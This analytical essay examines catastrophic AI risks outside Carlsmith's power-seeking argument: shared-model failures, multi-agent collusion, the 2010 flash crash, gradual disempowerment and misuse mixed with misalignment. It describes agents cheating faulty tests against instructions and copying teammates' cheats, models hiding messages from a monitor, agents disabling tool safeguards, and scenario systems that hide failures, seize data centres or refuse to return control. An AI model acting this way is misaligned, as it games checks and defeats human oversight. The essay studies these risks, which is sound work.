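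### One flawed model in many institutions

Suppose ten electricity companies each rely on a model that fails in one crisis out of 100. If the models fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same crisis is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten companies use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures per crisis is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they all happen at once, when no company can help another. This can happen without the companies influencing one another, unlike a failure that grows as separate AI systems react to each other.

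Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. An AI model could have a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, such as a severe heatwave or a new disease, and those conditions could affect many institutions at once.

Buying models from different companies might not solve the problem. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models and found that 27 pairs gave significantly different answers on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was against it. Most people will welcome that agreement, but if the models agreed as closely on a wrong answer, nobody would have an adviser that disagreed.

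Most shared failures would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. The dangerous ones are failures of models used to prevent some other catastrophe. If every DNA supplier used the same screening model, for example, an order that one supplier wrongly approved would probably get past all the others. A shared failure could easily do more than a trillion dollars of damage, but Power-Seeking would still be false, because it also requires that AI systems cause the damage by seeking power.

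### Whether people could contain the harm

Carlsmith expects people to contain the harm from a system that has limited power and does not resist correction. This is convincing for his example of a flawed electrical grid, because people notice a blackout at once. It also fits the CrowdStrike failure. The disruption was enormous, but people identified the faulty update within hours and had most systems working again within days.

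The argument is weaker when the harm can continue without the system that caused it. Switching off a design tool does not stop a pathogen that is already spreading, and anyone who released the pathogen on purpose may resist correction even though the tool does not. In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they are good at copying themselves, though they lack the AI's intelligence. Covid-19 spread around the world without any intelligence and despite great efforts to contain it, but it came nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

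Nuclear war leaves even less room for correction, because people can't recall a missile after discovering that the warning was false. A warning system that controls no weapons can still cause a launch if leaders have arranged to act on its reports within minutes.

People also can't correct an error they haven't noticed. If a hundred health agencies use different models to track outbreaks, a mistaken model will stand out because its results differ from the others'. If they all use the same model, the agencies may take its mistake for fact.

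Carlsmith's case is still strong for most software failures. Even a terrible pandemic or nuclear war might leave enough survivors to rebuild civilisation, and so not meet his definition of an existential catastrophe. That is a reason to give these routes a low probability. But the fact that the software does not resist correction is only weak evidence that they are unlikely, because in the worst cases there would be no time to correct it or correcting it would not help.

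### Non-agentic AI as a safer design

Some researchers hope to reduce the danger from AI by building systems that are not agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a limited task, rather than one agent with broad aims. People could then automate even AI research without building a system that aimed to control anything.

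*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific proposal, a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world rather than act in it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Scientists could use it to speed up research. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

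Building systems with no aims in the world would address Carlsmith's reason for worrying about planners, since such systems have no use for power. It would not remove the dangers of the tools. Accurate answers about biology could still help someone make a weapon, and if most of the world's agents relied on one guardrail model, an error in it would affect all of them. Carlsmith notes that a sophisticated enough predictor might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow, so designers would have to make sure that a system built only to answer questions did not become a planner.

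Another objection is commercial. Carlsmith cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that tools that give advice tend to become parts of agents that act on it, because people ultimately want to arrive without driving rather than get good advice about which route to drive. Carlsmith was cautious about this argument because people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI system will need for a task.

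Developments since then support Branwen. Companies now sell language models as agents that can operate specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, cites evaluations in which agents could already choose biological tools and carry out initial tasks with them. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. A design tool that is not an agent can therefore become part of a system that plans if somebody else connects it to an agent.

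If tools turned out to be nearly as useful as agents, and Carlsmith lowered his credence in Incentives from 80% to 40% as a result, his overall estimate would halve, from 5.1% to about 2.6%. The share of futures in which Incentives is the first false premise would triple, from 13% to 39%. People in those futures would have less to fear from power-seeking agents, but they would probably rely even more on design tools, automated warnings and shared models.

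## Harm from many systems interacting

The six premises already allow for a catastrophe caused by many systems. In premise 5, misaligned power-seeking scales up "in aggregate", so no single system has to take over the world. Carlsmith thinks ordinary business decisions could lead to this. A company that deploys a slightly risky system keeps the profit but shares the risk with everyone else, much as a coal plant does with its emissions. If each of 1,000 deployments had an independent 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

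In a reply to one of his reviewers, which Open Philanthropy published, he imagines a world dominated by powerful systems that each maximise clicks on a different website. The systems compete and hold one another in check, but people still lose control because no human institution can compete with any of them. The premises cover this story because every system in it has a bad objective.

The premises leave out harm that no single system's objectives explain. Thousands of AI systems could each do what their owners want and still cause a financial system or a military balance to collapse by reacting to one another. The first false premise would then be Power-Seeking, or Alignment Difficulty if well-behaved systems were also easy to build.

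### Failure to coordinate, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

Driving is a simple case of coordination. Everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right, but a mixture is deadly. In one test of this with language models, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described street scenes to both, and each chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

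The researchers built the clash into the training, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real cars would block an ambulance. But each model had learned a good rule, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except when the systems have no time to communicate.

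Better communication helps less when the agents have different goals. Suppose two companies fish the same lake and each lets an AI system set its catch. The table gives each company's profit for the season in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B limits its catch | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits its catch** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A overfishes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If system B limits its catch, system A earns its owner 4 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If B overfishes, A earns 1 by overfishing and nothing by holding back. A therefore earns more by overfishing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both overfish and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by holding back. Neither system is misaligned, because each made its owner as much money as it could, given what the other did. Aligning them more closely with their owners would not change this outcome,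 but an enforceable limit on catches would.

The companies may do better if they expect to meet again. Suppose each season is followed by another with probability p, and each system holds back until the other overfishes, then overfishes in every later season. Holding back earns an average total of 3/(1 − p). Overfishing from the start earns 4 in the first season and 1 in each later one, for an average total of 4 + p/(1 − p). Holding back earns at least as much whenever p is one third or more.

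That gives the systems a reason to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution over many rounds. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model can become more skilled at serving its owner without becoming more restrained in its use of a shared resource.

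Collusion is a problem because people sometimes rely on agents not to cooperate. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Economists later found that the software had raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They inferred collusion from the prices. A program can collude without being told to, because it can learn from experience that undercutting a rival only starts a price war.

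Collusion between AI systems could do more serious harm than raising petrol prices, because it could disable a safeguard. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to watch another, which fails if the two cooperate. In another 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Motwani and colleagues told language models to hide messages in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model looked for them. GPT-4 passed its message undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 18%. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measured their ability to collude, not their inclination. The six premises would cover AI systems that used this ability to conceal a misaligned bid for power, but not obedient programs that learned to cheat customers together.

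### How automated traders amplified a crash

Programs that respond to one another can produce results that nobody would have chosen. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon adjusted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. People then corrected the price. A year earlier, the same kind of feedback had briefly reduced the value of the US stock market by about $1 trillion.

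On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with the market already falling, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and took no account of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

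High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms try not to hold much for long, so their programs soon began to sell as well. Too few other buyers were left, and the programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves in "hot potato" trading. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official investigation, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts within seconds, or 49% of the total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

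This trading raised the volume, which made the original program sell faster. Its sales pushed prices down and gave the other programs more contracts to trade among themselves. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were not acting as middlemen sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. The fall spread to shares as traders moved between the two markets. Buy orders for a popular fund that tracks the index shrank to a quarter of their morning level.

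The exchange's software stopped the fall in the E-mini by automatically halting trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, just after the price had reached its lowest point of the day. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no trades could go through (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Buyers returned after the pause and the price began to rise, even though the original program went on selling until 2:51. Many shares took longer to recover.

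The high-frequency programs had not malfunctioned. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of individual trades and found that the firms running them traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Later research has generally concluded that these firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their way of trading had done little harm earlier that week, but it contributed to the crash because one large seller had changed the conditions.

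The sum involved matches the damage threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but most of the loss lasted less than an hour and no program was seeking power. Intervening was also easy because every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, which had already installed the brake. Regulators soon extended the idea with a rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), that halted trading in any share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within the previous five. No one operates a similar switch for a war between two countries whose automated defences react to each other, and missile strikes, unlike trades, can't be cancelled afterwards.

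### Cheating that spreads between agents

The trading programs followed fixed rules, but language-model agents can pick up new behaviour from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how readily this happens in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which no correct answer could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce whatever the test expected, which its instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

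In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a further experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats that agents saw.

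| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The agents probably copied cheats both because they treated acceptance as permission and because they had learned a method that worked. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance label had some effect. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the cheats stayed in the record that other agents read, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

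To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random, apart from the planted cheater, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with a controlled record. But hardly any agents in teams of the same size cheated when their record was empty, so contagion is the most likely explanation.

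The spread of cheating also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although other researchers have found that an earlier Claude model readily copied teammates' hacks in a different setting. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without them. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. In a separate experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

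This is far from a catastrophe, since the agents broke a rule about a programming test and gained no power by doing so. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task. For the same process to threaten humanity, agents would have to copy something far more harmful, be able to do it on a vast scale, and spread it faster than people could respond. The results are more useful for deciding how to test models than for judging the risk of catastrophe, because they show that a model that almost always behaves well alone can behave badly among other agents, even with the same instructions and training.

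If agents did copy misaligned power-seeking from one another, the six premises would already cover it, because practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system receives, and these include other agents' messages. Someone who relies on tests of single agents may therefore underestimate the probability of Alignment Difficulty, but that would be an error in the estimate rather than a gap in the chain.

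### Whether aligning each system would be enough

Researchers disagree about how much attention to give these problems while nobody can reliably align even one advanced system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) say they think most technical safety research focuses too much on cases where one person or unified institution delegates tasks to one AI system. They call this single/single delegation and expect it not to last, because outsiders would demand a share of control over any powerful system and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have reasons to sell copies, and rivals to build their own systems. They expect the world would soon reach multi/multi delegation, in which many people rely on many systems.

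Even if every AI system served its user faithfully, users might still harm one another or the world they share. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that in ten years, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but if the fastest-growing industries were polluting ones, they could quickly wreck the environment, and people might compete destructively for power. Powerful AI that does what each user asks could have a similar effect. An automated economy could keep running in conditions that would kill people, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and clean water, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars.

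They do not predict that this will happen. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason for optimism, because countries signed this treaty banning the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Their examples for the pessimistic view are the flash crash and the First World War, in which generals had modern weapons but outdated tactics. They conclude that researchers should work on multi/multi delegation before the world depends on it. The examples suggest that speed matters a great deal, since acting within 14 years was soon enough for the ozone layer, but automated traders took only minutes to cause the flash crash.

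In a footnote, Carlsmith disagrees with Critch that multi/multi delegation should be the main focus, and says he would feel "substantially better" if someone solved single/single alignment. He does not argue the point there. His view is reasonable, since a solution would remove the main danger his report describes and give people trustworthy help with the rest. But he could feel substantially better while a good deal of risk remained, and Critch and Krueger are asking about that remaining risk. If both sides estimated it, they might disagree less about its size than about what researchers should do first.

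The remainder matters because so many futures fall into it. If Alignment Difficulty is the first premise to fail in 60% of futures, as in the second run of the earlier table, each 1% chance of catastrophe from interacting systems in those futures adds 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. That figure excludes the slower danger that competition will push people to hand over more and more decisions.

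Having many AI systems may also make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy in 2021, pointed out that the world already has many powerful agents with bad or selfish aims, and that they mostly keep one another in check. Amazon does not share humanity's overall goals, but laws and competitors restrain it. A rogue AI system would likewise face many other capable systems, some built to stop it. He thought it especially unlikely that American and Chinese military systems, designed to fight each other, would join forces against the people who built them.

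In his written replies, Carlsmith challenged the assumption that humans would still have capable AI systems on their side. He argued that if nobody knew how to align advanced AI, everyone who built it would build a misaligned version, and people could lose out without any conspiracy, while those systems fought among themselves. He agreed that setting AI systems to expose one another could help, but expected this to be a temporary fix at best unless people also learned to build aligned systems that could match the misaligned ones.

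Vaid's results partly support each of them. Agents built on the same model began cheating together after seeing a single accepted cheat, without any plan to cooperate, which is the kind of correlation that worried Carlsmith. But one model resisted completely, and warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating unless the record already contained an accepted cheat. Competing systems are a better check if they don't all share the same weakness.

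Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest if people can align their own systems, because then the defenders are reliable. But in that case, conflict between loyal systems becomes the main concern. American and Chinese military systems loyal to their governments would be unlikely to unite against humanity, but they could still start a war. Anyone who lowers their credence in Disempowerment because rival systems will restrain a rogue one should also consider how much the same rivalry adds to the risk outside the chain.

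## Gradual loss of human control without a seizure of power

Governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because they depend on them. People have influence through voting and choosing what to buy, but also because they can refuse to pay taxes, staff offices or serve in armies. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. If machines do most of the work, produce most of the culture and run most of the state, people could lose their influence over all three without any AI system seizing power.

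Kulveit and colleagues expect a gradual loss of human control to be global and permanent. They think it could lead to human extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and would no longer have the power to claim it. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

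### A government that stops needing its taxpayers

One of their examples is about tax. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on schools. If better schooling will eventually raise wages by $5 billion, the government gets $1.5 billion back, so it has a financial reason to spend the money. Once AI does most of the work, the same schooling might raise wages by only $500 million and bring in $150 million. A power station for data centres, whose owners pay tax on their profits, may then be a better investment. Ministers may still pay for schools because they care about children or fear the voters, but they would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

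Meanwhile, AI gives the state new ways to influence what people read and believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. If they can't organise, they will struggle to win a share of AI profits or a law that slows automation. Companies then automate more jobs, and the government needs its taxpayers even less. Competition also discourages countries from protecting their workers, because those that do may fall behind neighbours that don't.

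In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) questions why the loop should run in this direction. The economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well today, so each might help the others to keep doing so. People who own most of the wealth can pay for culture they like and press governments to protect them. Oil is a rough precedent for both possibilities. Many governments that live on oil revenue are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country with strong institutions may therefore keep them after its government stops needing taxes on wages, though Norway's government still needed Norwegians for nearly everything else.

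### Earlier versions of the story

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow catastrophe caused by AI pursuing goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train a machine to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because the number of reports provides a score to learn from. The police might therefore use AI that lowers the number of complaints, at first by solving crimes and eventually by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies would profit by manipulating customers, and when investors tried to do good with their money, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

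People would try to fix these problems, but the system would become too complicated for them to understand. They really would be getting richer for a while, so informed people could disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a moment when everyone recognised a problem. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to Carlsmith's argument. In it, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them get it. These systems stop cooperating during a war or a serious cyberattack, when people could not recover from widespread failures of automation. People might also lose control without visible destruction, if military leaders one day found that their automated forces ignored orders.

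*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) attributes the loss of control mainly to competition between companies. In its "production web" scenario, companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, replace their remaining workers on generous terms, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing and find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies aren't serving humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies go on producing until they have used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need.

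Critch told the story three times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. The outcome is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will still get there if one of them wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

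The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a single overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies accumulative risks as unintentional and caused by many agents. Its model of them begins with AI taking people's jobs and ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. Preventing this would depend largely on social policy, such as providing an income to people without jobs.

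*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms proposed by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption seems safer for gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may be booming, than for an accumulative collapse. A society whose banks and power grids are failing might also stop building data centres, which would slow the process.

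### Why the six premises leave it out

Gradual disempowerment can leave nearly everyone permanently powerless, the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise, even if his fourth premise, Power-Seeking, is false. People give AI systems power one decision at a time, so no system has to seek it. Workers might lose far more than $1 trillion in wages, but this would not count towards the fourth premise's damage threshold, because misaligned power-seeking would not have caused it. There might also be no warning shot, since every system could be doing its job well.

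As with harm from interacting systems, the first false premise is either Alignment Difficulty or Power-Seeking. If the first two premises are treated as certain, these two cases cover 74% of futures, so each 1% chance of a catastrophe by this route in those futures adds 0.74 percentage points to the total risk.

### Whether the machines must be misaligned

Christiano doubted that Critch's story could happen to people whose AI systems were aligned with them. He argued that a company's AI could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and still spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. He asked how the shareholders would then end up without the means to survive.

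Critch answered that a board might begin by regularly reviewing its automated chief executive's decisions, then find that the reviews slowed the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions would drift away from what the board wanted, and the board might tell it to go ahead anyway because competitors had already done so. Every board would wish the others would stop. Critch saw this mainly as a failure to strike a bargain, whereas Christiano thought that a system which kept its board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wanted was a standard example of misalignment.

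Critch and Christiano had a similar exchange about a later story of Christiano's, in which automated systems hack security cameras and seize data centres to make the world look safe and prosperous. Critch asked which of the machines were misaligned, and Christiano said all of them were. Each was looking for plans that people would judge good in hindsight, and could easily have worked out that its operators would not want what it was doing. Seizing data centres for this purpose is misaligned power-seeking, so the six premises can cover this story even if it unfolds slowly.

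Whether Carlsmith's argument covers a story therefore depends on how the systems would behave if people tried to change course. The argument covers stories in which a system would hide the problem to keep control, or would refuse to return control to its owner. It leaves out stories in which the system would answer honestly and step aside, but its owner never asks for fear of losing to a competitor. Systems can also be misaligned without seeking power, for example by telling users what they like to hear.

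| How the AI systems behave | Why people lose control | Whether the six premises cover it |
|---|---|---|
| They hide what they are doing to keep control, or resist correction | Owners can't take control back | Yes, if the damage exceeds $1 trillion and the other premises hold |
| They flatter users and play down bad news, but don't seek power | People hand over more because nobody warns them | No, because Power-Seeking is false |
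| They warn users honestly and obey them | People go ahead because they are competing with one another | No, because Power-Seeking is false, and perhaps Alignment Difficulty too |

It is hard to say whether Critch's automated chief executive is misaligned, because it gives a warning and then drifts. Another participant in the discussion suggested that this depends on how difficult the reviews are. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned and the board has made a reckless choice. If a review takes a large fraction of the effort it took to train the system, the case for calling it misaligned is much stronger.

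### Whether honest advisers would prevent it

Davidson thinks that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave a small group of people in charge. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own companies and land, and their AI systems can invest for them. The leaders of the main AI companies and of countries such as the United States and China would have truthful advisers to tell them that they were about to lose control. These leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they would have strong reasons to want one. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

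Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems were reasonably well aligned, they should make progress and help align their successors better. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of misaligned power-seeking. They might instead produce work that only looked good, but he expects people would probably notice.

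In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit asked whom the government's systems would be aligned with. If the systems served the state as an institution, presidents and ministers might end up approving decisions they no longer made. If they served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which other people would fight. He pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money.

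Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to others. This history is accurate, and it suggests that rulers notice when they are losing power and resist. But those kings had soldiers to fight for them, while people who tried to take power back from automated institutions might have no army independent of AI.

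Davidson expects rich humans to decide what culture gets made because they will be paying for it. Kulveit also objected to this, arguing that culture shapes what people want to pay for. Kulveit's example was Elon Musk, who takes up ideas from anonymous social-media accounts whose owners have almost no money. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems producing the culture, but this helps only if the owners care about more than profit.

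Even good advice may not be enough to make governments act. Supporters of the gradual-disempowerment argument compare the problem to climate change, where scientists agree on the danger but governments have done too little. In the debate about Critch's story, Carl Shulman thought nuclear war was a better comparison, because a handful of governments could prevent the disaster and their own leaders would die if they failed. His comparison fits less well if people live comfortably while machines take over the rest of the future than if everybody is about to die, because today's leaders would lose little. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined them accepting a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Both outcomes can be existential catastrophes, but honest advisers offer much better protection when the leaders themselves are about to die.

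Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of this scenario. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, customers prefer systems that flatter them, and people adopt beliefs that justify whatever helps them get ahead. To keep up, they rely on AI systems that don't seek power but use more than 99% of their output for worthless ends. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It corresponds to the middle row of the table, so someone who finds it plausible should add its probability to Carlsmith's estimate.

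### The cost of keeping people in charge

The argument also requires competition to be strong enough to defeat anyone who keeps humans in control. One defender imagined two teams of people and their AI. The first team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible within a week, while the second adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expects it to be the first, which humans would no longer control.

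A critic replied that an aligned AI could pursue power just as effectively for the second team and let its people decide later how to use it. Keeping them alive would cost very little, since feeding all of humanity takes about 1% of world output today. Someone else objected that people want to live as well as they do now, which takes far more than food. But if AI made the economy 100 times larger, today's entire output would be 1% of the new total.

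The critic accepted that safety work would slow a developer down if alignment were still unsolved. Suppose the careful team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and spends one month on safety work that has a 50% chance of succeeding. It stays ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3. Its chance of both winning and solving alignment is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, compared with a 1/2 chance of winning if safety work took no time. The critic considered this an alignment failure rather than gradual disempowerment.

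A smaller disadvantage could matter if it never ended. Christiano considered someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is only about 31%. On either estimate, people could spend more on themselves than their competitors did, and their share of wealth would shrink very slowly. Critch thought small advantages might be dangerous because none would be large enough to make leaders step in. He estimated a chance of at least 10% this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

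Christiano's calculation is good evidence that loyal systems could protect the people they serve, provided those people already own something. It is little reassurance for someone who has no savings and can no longer earn a wage. Another of Kulveit's co-authors made a similar point about pensioners, who may starve if they lose their pensions, whereas workers who lose their savings can earn more.

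### When people hand over power by choice

The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted it to pay more attention to the possibility that people will give AI systems power voluntarily. The online essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a vicious cycle in which people grant AI more and more power until it controls the future, after which people probably don't survive for long.

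Carlsmith's last premise covers only unchosen disempowerment, so such a transfer would not count as a catastrophe under it. It could still be an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruined the future, but it could also turn out well. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI might be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Christian Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave the last premise 80% rather than 95%, and thought that in some of these futures people should have given the systems power but failed to.

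People can rely on AI without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, treats people as empowered if they see their situation accurately, know what matters to them and act on it. By that standard, someone may lose nothing by following good advice, but they have lost a great deal if they follow it because they no longer understand their situation, even if they chose to ask for it.

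In a gradual handover, people might agree to each step without agreeing to the overall result. For example, a hospital that lets software choose its suppliers has not agreed to let machines run the world, and neither have its patients. Few of these decisions would meet Carlsmith's standard of sharing power deliberately and with full understanding. If people could still reverse these decisions, the transfer of power would not be permanent, so it would not yet be the disempowerment he describes.

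Estimating the risk from this route therefore requires both the chance of a permanent handover and the chance that the resulting future is disastrous. If these chances were 5% and 50% in the 74% of futures where Alignment Difficulty or Power-Seeking is the first false premise, the route would add about 1.9 percentage points to the total. The 50% could be far too high if the systems in charge were well aligned, or far too low if they had only learned to appear aligned.

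## Misuse combined with misalignment

People who mean to do harm may use AI systems that don't obey them. Suppose a general orders an AI system to seize control of his country, and it succeeds but then refuses to hand control to him. This is misuse because the general wanted a coup, but it is also misalignment because nobody who built the system wanted it to refuse. Researchers who study misuse and researchers who study misalignment may each leave this case to the other group, so that neither covers it.

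The usual definitions make it likely that catastrophes combining misuse with misalignment will be left out or counted twice. Carlsmith's premises count power-seeking only if the designers did not intend it. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions, such as wars fought with AI weapons and dictatorships that nobody can overthrow, and leaves out those in which an AI system clearly works against its operators' decisions. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* mentions that a group of people might use AI to seize power, but sets this aside to concentrate on AI systems that seize power themselves. Each choice is sensible for a single piece of research, but it is a mistake to add the results together and treat the sum as the whole risk.

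Some cases that combine misuse and misalignment are still counted. In one of Martin's scenarios, a hacker group backed by a rogue state releases a computer virus that makes AI systems throughout the economy behave destructively. The systems' owners do not want this, but the scenario fits Martin's definition because people launched the attack and the systems malfunction without pursuing aims of their own. Cases are most likely to be left out when a person intends harm and the system competently does something else.

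### Which premise fails in a mixed case

The table takes four combinations and assumes that every premise before the one named is true.

| Case | First false premise | Treatment in a misuse estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sets an AI system to seek power and loses control of it | Power-Seeking, if the designers built in the resistance; possibly none, if they did not | Probably left out, because the system disobeys |
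| A reckless builder skips easy precautions | Alignment Difficulty | Included only if recklessness counts as misuse |
| A small group seizes power with AI that is secretly loyal to it | Power-Seeking, if the group counts as the designer | Included, unless the system turns on the group |
| A misaligned system gains human accomplices | Possibly none | Perhaps included, and so counted twice |

The general's system seized the country on his orders, so the seizure was intended and does not count towards Power-Seeking, but the system's refusal to hand the country over to him does count. If the refusal alone does more than $1 trillion of damage and leaves people permanently powerless, all six premises can be true, and the 5% estimate already includes the case.

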